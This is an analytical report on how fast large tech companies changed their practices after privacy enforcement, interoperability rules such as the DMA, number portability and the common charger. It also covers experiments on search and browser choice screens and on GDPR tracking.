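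Nguyen and colleagues (2021) ran 86,163 Android apps for *Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)* and found that 28.8% sent personal data to other companies without first asking for consent. Reyes and colleagues (2018) tested 5,855 popular free children's apps for *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* and concluded that most were potentially breaking US law on children's data, mainly through code supplied by advertising and analytics companies.

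These rates describe thousands of mostly small companies, so they are a poor guide to how a dominant firm will respond to an order addressed to it by name. Google responded quickly to one such order. In January 2022 the French regulator fined it €150 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google had three months to fix this or pay a further €100,000 a day. It began adding a "Reject all" button in April. Anyone could see whether Google had added the button, but checking whether such a button works on an ordinary website requires a crawler.

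### Face recognition in Illinois

A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans. Anyone affected can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, without waiting for a regulator to act. Facebook began scanning faces in uploaded photos in late 2010 to suggest whom to tag, and Illinois users sued in April 2015.

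In August 2019 an appeals court rejected Facebook's argument that the users had suffered no real harm, and allowed the case to continue for the whole class of about 6.9 million people. Facebook faced damages of at least $1,000 per person, or $6.9 billion in total. The next month Facebook replaced the tagging feature with a face recognition setting that new users had to turn on. It agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020 and raised this to $650 million after Judge James Donato questioned whether the amount was enough.

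In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system worldwide and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The first change in practice came 4.4 years after the suit, and the full shutdown came after 6.6 years. The settlement did not require a worldwide shutdown, so it cannot be the only cause. Facebook cited public concern and unclear rules as reasons for the shutdown. A July 2019 federal order had also required the company to get consent for face recognition.

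Meta has partly brought back face recognition. In October 2024 it began testing the technology to catch scam ads that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. It initially left out Illinois and Texas, which has a similar law, as well as the EU, the UK and South Korea. In 2025 it extended the checks to the EU and the UK with users' consent. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta also planned to put face recognition in its smart glasses. For a base rate, this case counts as a reversal because Meta stopped scanning people's faces by default to suggest tags, although it remained interested in the technology.

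### Children's data on YouTube

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires US websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data. YouTube said its main site was for older users, but told toy companies how popular it was with children. In April 2018 more than twenty campaign groups complained to the FTC that YouTube tracked young viewers to sell ads.

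In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, about 0.1% of its parent company's revenue that year. From January 2020 YouTube asked everyone who uploaded videos to say which were made for children. It stopped showing personalised ads on those videos and turned off their comments, whatever the viewer's age. These changes came 21 months after the complaint.

This counts as a working change, although YouTube relies heavily on uploaders' labels and still shows personalised ads on mislabelled children's videos. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to label some of its videos as made for children. Google's own settlement was easy for it to accept because YouTube could show other ads on children's videos and keep personalised ads on the rest.

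### The FTC's orders against Facebook

In December 2009 privacy groups complained to the FTC that Facebook had made public some information its users had chosen to keep private. The resulting order became final in August 2012. It carried no fine, but for twenty years it barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required the company to get their consent before sharing more than their settings allowed. Outside assessors had to check Facebook's privacy programme every two years.

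The FTC's 2012 order brought a formal change at Facebook but did not reliably change its practices, and the company continued to share data with app developers. Around 2014 a developer collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and passed it to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The press exposed this in March 2018. In July 2019 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking the 2012 order and settled for $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy fine in the world.

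The 2019 settlement created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. It barred the company from targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for account security. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against it, mainly because it left the advertising business as it was. The fine was less than one month's revenue, and revenue grew by more than 20% the following year. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of breaking the 2019 order too, which Meta disputes.

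Later evidence suggests that Facebook changed its practices slowly. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge found that it had notified users about only two apps out of thousands, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

### Whether damages and deletion work faster than fines

A company can treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business, since the amount does not grow while the practice continues. Per-person damages and deletion orders should make delay less profitable. When damages are set per person, the total rises with the number of people affected, and plaintiffs can seek them even if the regulator is unwilling to act. A deletion order takes away the data, and sometimes the software trained on it, that the company gained during the delay.

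| Practice | Complaint or suit | Working change | Years | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook face recognition, EU | August 2011 | October 2012 | 1.2 | Regulator's audit and deletion |
| YouTube children's data, US | April 2018 | January 2020 | 1.7 | Fine and specific order |
| Facebook face recognition, US | April 2015 | September 2019 | 4.4 | Damages per person and FTC order |
| Meta's personalised ads, EU | May 2018 | January 2026, disputed | 7.7 | Fines and threat of daily penalties |
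| Facebook data sharing, US | December 2009 | Not established | None by 2019 | Orders, then a $5 billion fine |

The fastest case supports deletion as a remedy. Complaints from Austrian students in 2011 led the Irish regulator to audit Facebook, which then turned off face recognition in the EU and deleted the face recognition data without paying a fine. But Facebook still had the photos, and it brought the feature back in Europe in 2018 for users who agreed to it. Deletion lasts only if the company cannot easily collect the data again or rebuild what it deleted. The FTC has also made smaller firms delete software built on improperly collected data. In 2022 it did so with a children's weight-loss service owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers). No comparable order has applied to a large firm's main product.

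Damages per person seem to change practices more slowly than their supporters suggest. Facebook fought the Illinois suit for more than four years. It changed the feature within a month of the appeals ruling that made billions in damages a realistic threat, but the FTC order had arrived only weeks before, so the threat of damages may not have caused the change. Google paid $100 million in 2022 to settle a similar Illinois claim over face grouping in Google Photos and kept the feature. Law360's *Meta Tries To Trim Facebook Users' UK Class Action* reports that a British claim on behalf of 46 million Facebook users is still held up over which kind of payment they can seek.

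The table suggests that a practice's value to the company mattered more than the type of penalty. Photo tagging brought in little money directly, and children's videos were a small part of YouTube's business. Personalised advertising pays for almost everything Meta does, and that case took the longest of those that arguably led to a working change.

New Mexico has tried penalties large enough to matter even to Meta. Its attorney general sued over Facebook's privacy promises, and in September 2026 a jury found 43.9 million violations of state consumer law. At up to $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, which is five times the FTC's 2019 fine (EconoTimes, *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct*, 2026). Most other states had settled their privacy claims that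 summer for about $500 million in total (Rijo, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, 2026).

Even so, the penalty was only 11% of the maximum, and the Illinois settlement was 9% of the minimum the law allowed for the whole class. Courts and plaintiffs seem unwilling to collect the full amount when millions of people are involved. Legislators can also reduce what companies owe. In 2024 Illinois limited its law to one payment per person, after the state's highest court had allowed a separate claim for every scan. A company that expects such cuts will take the threat less seriously. Meta's shares rose 2% after the New Mexico ruling, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026).

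The ruling makes delay more expensive for Meta, because 15% interest adds $3.75 billion a year to the penalty. The attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years, and if Meta lost after four years it would owe $40 billion. An appeal of that length that either cancels the whole penalty or fails is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 37.5%, leaving aside legal costs and what Meta could earn on the money in the meantime. Meta intends to appeal and says it is confident of winning. The judge has postponed any decision on changing Meta's conduct, so more than eight years after the scandal the case has produced a penalty but no order to change a practice.

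A settlement over children's use of Facebook and Instagram went further. Most US states sued Meta in October 2023, partly for collecting data from children under 13, and Meta settled in August 2026, days into the trial. It had already lost similar cases in New Mexico and Los Angeles. The promised changes include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and an independent auditor (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Rijo puts the total at up to $18.59 billion, about $5.3 billion of which depends on further conditions.

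The states got those promises 34 months after suing, faster than the Illinois users got theirs. California's attorney general expects the changes within months. If the auditor confirms them, this case will be the best evidence so far that very large claims can change a valuable practice in about three years. But the effect of the money can't be separated from that of two lost trials and growing anger among parents.

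## Rules that make products work with rivals

An interoperability duty requires a company to make its product work with rivals' products. This usually means building something new, whereas most of the orders against Google, Apple and Meta required the company to stop doing something. Companies resist these duties because customers find it hard to leave when their phone number, files or headphones work with only one supplier.

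The changes these rules require depend on the product. A phone carrier has to let customers keep their numbers when they switch networks. A software company may have to publish a protocol, the exact rules two programs follow to exchange messages. The owner of an operating system may have to open an interface, a set of commands that lets other companies' apps and devices use functions such as notifications. A device maker may have to adopt a shared connector.

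The company that has to make its product work with rivals' products also knows the most about how to do it, which gives it room to delay. In a hypothetical case, a company documents 95 of the 100 messages that a computer sends when an employee logs in. A rival's server that handles those 95 still can't log anyone in. The regulator can see the failure but can't easily tell whether the company hid the other five messages or never wrote them down. The company may also set the price of access, the tests a rival must pass and the date of the next software update.

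### Mobile phone numbers and Microsoft's servers

Until the late 1990s, phone networks used the first six digits of an American phone number to identify which carrier should receive a call, so anyone who changed mobile carrier needed a new number. To fix this, carriers had to use a shared database. The caller's network looks up the number there and sends the call to the carrier that now serves it.

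The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ordered mobile carriers in July 1996 to offer number portability by June 1999. The carriers had to change their systems, which also used phone numbers to identify handsets roaming on other networks. They repeatedly asked for more time, and the FCC moved the deadline to March 2000, then to November 2002 and finally to November 2003. Verizon Wireless asked the FCC to drop the requirement, then sued alongside the industry's trade association and lost in June 2003. Portability began in the largest urban areas on 24 November 2003, 7.4 years after the order.

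Engineering explains only part of the delay. American landline carriers offered portability in large cities by the end of 1998, and British mobile carriers offered it from January 1999. The American mobile rule changed the market once it took effect. Millions of people moved their numbers, and the economist Minjung Park found that prices fell by about 1% for the smallest calling plans and almost 7% for the largest.

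The European case against Microsoft concerned work group servers, the machines that manage log-ins, shared files and printing in an office. Sun Microsystems, which sold such servers, wanted them to work with Windows computers as well as Microsoft's own servers did. Microsoft refused to provide the information Sun needed to do this, and Sun complained to the European Commission in December 1998. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose complete and accurate specifications.

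Microsoft asked a court to suspend the order and lost that December. It then produced thousands of pages of documentation, which the independent trustee overseeing the remedy judged unusable for programmers. Microsoft replied that the Commission had never made clear what it wanted, and offered access to source code instead. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. The daily fine was about 1.6% of Microsoft's average daily revenue.

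The two sides also fought over price. Microsoft first asked rivals for almost 7% of their product revenue in exchange for the information and the related patents. In October 2007, a month after losing its main appeal, it agreed to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000. The Commission later fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court reduced the fine to €860 million. In total, the penalties for disobeying the order came to more than twice the original fine.

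Microsoft complied 3.6 years after the decision and 8.9 years after the complaint. The EU's evaluators later rated the remedy only partly effective. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other servers work with Windows computers, obtained the documentation in December 2007. They took another five years to release a version that could replace Microsoft's log-in server.

### The common charger

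In 2009, phones sold in Europe used about thirty kinds of charger. That June, under pressure from the European Commission, ten manufacturers including Apple, Nokia and Samsung pledged to support the micro-USB connector from 2011. The voluntary pledge helped reduce the thirty kinds to about three, but it allowed adapters, so Apple sold one and kept its own connector. In 2012, Apple moved the iPhone to another connector of its own, Lightning, which accessory makers paid Apple to license.

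The European Commission proposed a common-charger law in September 2021, and the EU adopted it in November 2022. It requires a USB-C port on phones and other small devices sold from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from April 2026. Apple objected that a fixed connector would hold back innovation and turn millions of old cables into waste. The Commission can update the standard, which partly addresses the first objection.

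Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline. That was more than fourteen years after the pledge but only ten months after the law. Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, probably because a separate European model would have cost more. Software changes are much easier to limit to one region, and Apple has done so with most of the changes it made for the Digital Markets Act.

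### WhatsApp and other messaging services

The Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger if they ask. Meta must keep end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. Each service therefore needs encryption compatible with Meta's and a safe way to exchange keys. Meta asks partners to use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses, or to show that their own protocol is equally secure.

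The law sets a deadline for each function but lets Meta choose how to meet it. Individual messages were due first, followed by group chats within two years of designation and voice and video calls within four, in September 2027. Meta published its terms for WhatsApp in March 2024 and for Messenger that November, and extended both to group chats in September 2025.

BirdyChat and Haiket became the first services to connect with WhatsApp in November 2025, twenty months after the duty to connect with rivals began. According to the European Commission, BirdyChat combines messaging with a productivity suite, while Haiket focuses on voice messages and transcribes them. Several established services had expressed interest but had not connected by April 2026. The Commission says the two launches confirm demand, but two start-ups are weak evidence of it.

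Established rivals have reasons not to connect to WhatsApp. Signal and Threema, both known for strong privacy, have said that doing so would weaken the protection they offer. A rival could also attract fewer new users, because people on WhatsApp could reach its members without installing its app. This case counts as a formal change and a narrow working change, with no market change so far.

### Opening the iPhone to other makers' devices

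Apple's headphones and watches have long worked with the iPhone in ways that other brands could not match. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give other companies free and effective access to the same functions. This duty applied from March 2024, and a year later the Commission adopted two specification decisions, which set out in detail how Apple must carry it out. One covers nine iPhone features for connected devices, and the other covers how Apple handles requests for access.

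By December 2025, Apple had enabled at least four of the nine features for other makers:

- pairing a device by bringing it close to the phone
- improved notifications on other devices
- reading and writing data by near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio used for contactless cards
- fast direct Wi-Fi connections

Apple had until the end of 2026 to open the other features, which include automatic Wi-Fi connection, automatic audio switching and close-range wireless file transfer. Makers of headphones, watches and other accessories benefit most.

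Companies can also ask Apple and Google for access to further functions. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report listed solutions for 22. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. Some requests may be unreasonable or duplicates, so these figures do not measure how often Apple and Google refused valid requests.

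Apple has withheld some new features from European users. In September 2025 it delayed live translation through AirPods, iPhone screen mirroring on Macs, and two location features in Apple Maps (Fortune, 2025). It brought live translation to the EU that December.

A larger dispute began in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its rebuilt assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) lists other missing functions, including new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" and an 18-month rollout, but regulators rejected both, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The Commission replied that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's,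 and Apple's only". Techopedia reports that Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner then held talks, which Reuters described as constructive, but that Apple had given no release date.

Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the Act. This suggests that the obstacle is the duty to give rival assistants equal access, rather than general European privacy law. Apple can comply by withholding a feature from everyone, because it then has no advantage to share with rivals. European users lose the feature in the meantime, and an assessment of the law should count that loss against it.

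Apple is also fighting the duty in court. It told judges in October 2025 that the Act imposed "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). In July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced. The General Court declared Apple's objection to the interoperability provision inadmissible, so it did not decide whether the provision is lawful.

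Apple's challenges to the two specification decisions are separate. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports that Apple argues the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The challenge was still open in late July 2026, according to *Legal Corner* (2026) by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software. Apple has had to comply in the meantime.

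### Google's Android and search data

The European Commission opened two specification proceedings against Google on 27 January 2026 and finished both on 16 July. The first gives rival AI assistants access to 11 Android features that Google had largely reserved for its own assistant, Gemini. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and let it read the screen or place an order in another app. Google must make most of this possible by 1 August 2027, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services. It has another year to make several assistants respond to voice commands on the same phone.

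The second decision concerns search data, the records of queries and clicks that rivals need to improve their own search engines. The Act has required Google to share anonymised data since March 2024. But Google's first version removed 90–100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots that offer search, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. No meaningful uptake followed, and two years of talks did not solve the problem.

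The July decision describes the dataset field by field and lets Google charge for the extra costs of sharing it, plus a limited return. It requires Google to finish the dataset by November 2026 and set its price by January 2027, when sharing begins. A search engine can apply if it has operated in the EU for two years and has at least 50,000 monthly users there. A company less than two years old needs the same number of users and €50 million in investment. These conditions exclude many small start-ups.

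Both decisions are binding, but specification proceedings cannot lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google misses a deadline, the Commission would have to open a separate case to punish it.

Google appealed both decisions on 29 September 2026. It also asked the General Court to suspend the search data order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If the court agrees, rivals could wait years for the data even if Google eventually loses its appeal.

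### Security and privacy

Apple and Google say these duties put users at risk. Apple gave this as its reason for delaying live translation. The iPhone processes the conversation on the device, and Apple wanted more time to keep it private when the user wears another company's earphones. A Commission spokesperson replied that nothing in the Act requires lower privacy or security standards, in remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

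Google has a stronger argument on search data. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's competition director as saying people use search for "their most personal questions", including medical worries. Similar data exposed people in 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with the user names replaced by numbers. Reporters identified one woman by reading all the searches listed under her number.

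The Commission designed its method to prevent this kind of identification. Google must remove account details, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily tell which searches came from the same person. It must also delete searches that contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they get data, and they can't use it to train general-purpose AI models.

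Some privacy risk remains, because a filter that missed one sensitive search in every million shared would let through a thousand in every billion. But stricter filtering makes the data less useful, and Google profits when its rivals get worse data. Its privacy concern can be sincere and still be a poor reason to let Google choose the filter alone. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also objects to sharing the data without users' knowledge and consent, an objection that better anonymisation would not fully address.

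The Android order raises a different problem, because an attacker who took control of an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious damage. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that this access would bypass safeguards built into the phone. The Commission partly accepted this point and lets Google require certification for five of the most sensitive features, under published criteria and with a decision within four weeks of each application.

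Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this certification system gives Google too much control over its competitors. Google writes the detailed criteria, approves the outside certifiers and can suspend an assistant it considers harmful. The article also says the decision is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission said that a company could not choose which rivals benefit and that trust was too subjective to justify a restriction. It suggests that the Commission most likely considers AI assistants riskier than headphones and watches. That distinction seems reasonable, but Google could still use slow or demanding certification to delay its rivals.

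### Whether precise rules work faster

| Case | What the rule specified | Rule or order | First usable result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile numbers, US | The result and a date | July 1996 | November 2003 | 7.4 |
| Microsoft's protocols, EU | Complete and accurate information | March 2004 | October 2007 | 3.6 |
| Common charger, EU | An exact connector and a date | November 2022 | September 2023 (iPhone) | 0.8 |
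| WhatsApp, EU | Functions and dates, but no method | November 2022 | November 2025 (two small services) | 3.0 |
| iPhone functions, EU | Nine named features with dates | March 2025 | By December 2025 (at least four features) | 0.8 |
| Android for AI assistants, EU | 11 named features with dates | July 2026 | Due by August 2027 | 1.0 if on time |
| Google search data, EU | Contents, price formula and dates | July 2026 | Due in January 2027 | 0.5 if on time |

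The charger law was the most precise rule in the table and produced one of the fastest changes. Number portability was also easy to define and test, but it took the longest. One important difference is that the FCC could postpone its own deadline, and did so three times, while the EU would have needed to amend a law to postpone the charger deadline. A precise rule does little to speed up change if companies can persuade the regulator to keep postponing the deadline.

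The charger was also easy to regulate. USB-C already existed, most new Android phones had it, and Apple had used it on some iPads since 2018. Lightning licences earned Apple little compared with iPhone sales. Legislators could not have written an equally short rule for encrypted messaging, because the services first had to work out how to connect safely. Comparing the two cases therefore exaggerates the effect of writing a precise rule.

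The iPhone case gives better evidence because the company, the law and the product stayed the same. Apple had been under a general duty for a year when the Commission found it necessary to specify the nine features. At least four of them worked within nine months of that decision. This suggests that making the requirements precise itself helps, although Apple may already have started the engineering, and a detailed order also makes a later fine easier to justify. The Google search decision could provide a second test, since two years under the general duty produced almost nothing that rivals could use.

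Microsoft eventually complied without a new order, after daily penalties and a failed appeal. Heavy pressure can make up for vague wording, but in this case that took more than three and a half years. Much of the dispute was about what counted as complete information and a fair price. The Commission settled both kinds of question in advance for Google's search data.

The final Android decision is less precise than the draft about how Google must provide some functions. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission removed several requirements for Google to provide application programming interfaces (APIs), which outside developers can call and test. Google must still deliver equivalent functions, but it can choose the method. A developer could have shown a breach of the draft rules by calling an API that did not work, but the Commission may now have to show that rival assistants perform worse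 than Gemini, which takes more staff and testing.

The broader wording may be worth some loss of precision in a fast-changing market. If the order named only one API, Google could leave it open while moving Gemini to a better one. The decision instead requires Google to share new functions of the 11 features as soon as its own services can use them.

Detailed rules also take time to prepare. The search data decision gives Google about six months from adoption to start sharing, but it came 28 months after Google's duty began. If sharing starts on time, rivals will have waited 34 months, most of it while the details of what the order should require were worked out.

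## Experiments on what changes after a practice ends

Giving rivals access to Google's search data will raise their market share only if people then switch to them. Economists have studied several similar cases to learn whether market shares, prices or the number of products change after a dominant firm gives up a practice. Some randomly assigned people to different conditions, but most used natural experiments, comparing a place where a rule changed with places where it stayed the same.

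The standard method for a natural experiment is difference-in-differences. If a small browser's share rises by 3 percentage points in countries with a new rule and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 points. The estimate is right only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries without the rule.

### Prompts, paid trials and defaults

Google may handle about 90% of web searches because its product is better, because users never change the default, or because they have never tried anything else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment designed to separate these explanations.

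In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The 1,461 people in the final sample kept it for two months, and about 96% of them were Google users at the start. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to these groups:

| Group | Treatment | Bing's share of searches by the end |
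|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Advice on browser bookmarks | 1% |
| Prompt (149) | Had to choose a default search engine, with help changing it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial (385) | Offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 22% |
| Changed default (136) | Offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, then no reminder | About 40% |

Only 1.2% of the prompt group, about two people, chose Bing. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 5%, which is still far below the result of the paid trial. Of those who switched to Bing for money, 33% kept it when they had to choose again without payment. People who accept such an offer may like Bing more than most, but the 22% in the table avoids this bias because it includes everyone who refused.

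In a survey of people who stayed with Bing after the trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected. In the changed-default group, 38% of those still using Bing preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Being the default therefore protects Google mainly by keeping people from trying a rival, and a prompt does little to change that.

The prompt to choose a search engine led 14% of the Bing users in the experiment to switch to Google, so a rule requiring choice screens on every device, including those that default to Bing, might increase Google's share.

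Allcott and colleagues then used the results to simulate remedies for the US desktop market, where Bing's share starts at 11%. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would add 1.3 points to that share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. A delayed choice screen, which starts everyone on Bing and asks them to choose later, would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

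Sharing Google's data with Bing had little effect in the simulation. Using Bing's search logs, the researchers estimated that the data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Bing also already has a lot of data, and each extra query helped less than the one before, so a small search engine could gain more from the European order than Bing would.

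The experiment left out phones, where changing a default may be harder, and its participants were younger and better educated than the average American. The Sloan Foundation and units of Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania helped pay for it. Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

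### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

After rulings against Google's control of search on Android phones, authorities in Europe, Russia and Turkey tried different remedies. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares the results with trends in other countries, using market shares that StatCounter estimates from page views. The EU's European Research Council supported the work.

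Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, used StatCounter data to measure the choice screens that the Digital Markets Act introduced in 2024, and an earlier one that the European Commission had required from Microsoft. The comparison group was other high-income countries. The table combines the estimates from both studies, with Vasquez Duque's in the first and last rows:

| Place and product | Start | What changed | Fall in the leader's share, in percentage points |
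|---|---|---|---|
| EU, browsers on Windows | 2010 | Choice screen | 2.1 (Internet Explorer) |
| Russia, search on Android | 2017 | Choice of three search engines on old and new devices, and an end to exclusive deals | More than 10 (Google) |
| European Economic Area, search on Android | 2020 | Choice screen on new devices only | Less than 1 (Google) |
| Turkey, search on Android | 2020 | Phone makers free to choose the default, with no choice screen | More than 10 (Google) |
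| EU, search under the Digital Markets Act | 2024 | Choice screens | 0.6 (Google) |

The European remedy of 2020 reached few people because users saw the screen only when they set up a new device. In an earlier version of their study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points of share if every Android device in the area had shown the screen. The screen also offered weak alternatives at first. Google auctioned three of the screen's four places to rivals until September 2021, when it made participation free and expanded the list to twelve. Decarolis and colleagues report in an online appendix that this redesign had no significant effect on Google's share.

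In Russia, Google had to compete on the screen with Yandex, a search engine that was already popular there. The same screen would probably have had less effect in a country without a strong local rival. The Russian authority ended Google's exclusive contracts at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the screen from the effect of ending the contracts.

Evidence from Turkey suggests that Google's payments to phone makers influence which search provider they choose. In Europe, letting phone makers leave out Google's search app had no visible effect on market shares. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that Google's payments gave phone makers enough reason to keep it. Turkey prohibited payments that had the same effect as the banned contract terms, and in May 2020 Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones there.

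But the Huawei deal covered phones running Huawei's own software services, which it developed after US export restrictions cut it off from Google's. Huawei would have had a reason to look for another search engine even without Turkey's order, so the Turkish figure probably overstates the remedy's effect.

Vasquez Duque concludes that choice screens rarely move more than 2% of users because most people already have the product they prefer. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues confirms that prompts have small effects but casts doubt on that explanation. If Google users had known what Bing was like when they turned it down, far fewer would have stayed with it after trying it.

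### Firefox and the 2024 browser screens

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about the browser choice screens that the Digital Markets Act has required on phones since March 2024. Vasquez Duque estimates that the screens cut Chrome's share by 1.8 percentage points and that no rival gained as much as half a point. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* that from the fifteenth month onward, daily use of Firefox in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

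Both findings can be true because Firefox started so small. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 iPhone users had Firefox as their browser. An increase of 113% would bring that to about 11, but would raise Firefox's market share by only 0.6 percentage points. The growth in users matters to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, while a regulator trying to weaken Apple or Google would care more about the change in market share.

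The studies also cover different periods. Vasquez Duque's data end in early 2025, and Firefox kept growing after that. Akesson and colleagues compared weekly Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries from January 2022 to December 2025. Their estimates imply that the gain on iPhones rose from 59% in the tenth month to 98% in the thirteenth.

In December 2024, at the start of that jump, Apple removed a "Not Now" button from its screen, required users to scroll through the whole list, and began putting a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. It also showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. The jump is good evidence that the details of a remedy matter, because the company, the phones and the law stayed the same. It is unclear whether the new design or the second showing contributed more to the jump.

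The gap between iPhones and Android is harder to interpret. Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users, while Google showed its screen mainly on new devices that had Chrome as the default. Chrome's icon also usually stayed in its prominent place after a user chose another browser. But Firefox already had several times as many users on Android as on iPhones in the EU, so the same number of new users would have been a smaller percentage increase on Android.

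Mozilla has an interest in these results. It supplied the data, employs two of the seven researchers, and had paid four of the others for an earlier project, but its *Six Million Selections Later* attributes the findings to "independent researchers". *Six Million Selections Later* also reports that people have picked Firefox on the screens more than six million times and that those who do are five times as likely to keep it. People who deliberately choose a browser probably like it more to begin with, so the screen may not explain why they stay.

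The data cover only Firefox, so they cannot show whether Firefox took users from Safari and Chrome or from other small browsers. One rival's gains are also weak evidence about other markets. Akesson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pape and Rossi, who found little sign that rival map services gained visitors after Google changed its map results to comply with the same law.

### Trackers and data vendors after the GDPR

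The GDPR took effect in May 2018, giving researchers another natural experiment. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) counted trackers on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. A tracker is software on a website that records what visitors do, often for another company. The European Research Council also supported this study.

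Tracking grew on sites both inside and outside the EU, but it grew less on EU sites. The average EU site went from 16.6 trackers before the law to 22.8 afterwards, while the average site outside the EU went from 9.3 to 19.4. If EU sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have averaged 26.7. Miller and colleagues therefore credit the law with keeping the average about four trackers, or 15%, lower than it would otherwise have been.

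That figure assumes that both groups would have added the same number of trackers without the law. If tracker counts on EU sites would instead have grown by the same percentage as on the others, they would have reached almost 35, and the law would have cut them by about 34%. If the other sites were only catching up from a low starting point, the true effect was smaller than 15%. Sites outside the EU also had to follow the law for their European visitors, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

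Miller and colleagues found the clearest drop among trackers that collect and share personal data, and a limited effect on advertising trackers. Their result revises the earlier finding that tracking fell for a few months and then recovered.

One of those earlier studies, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), measured concentration among the vendors that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. It followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect. Concentration rose by 17%, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. The relative shares of Google and Facebook increased, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*.

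Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted longer among advertising vendors. The law made every vendor riskier to use, which gave the largest firms a temporary advantage, but the evidence for a lasting shift across the whole market is weak.

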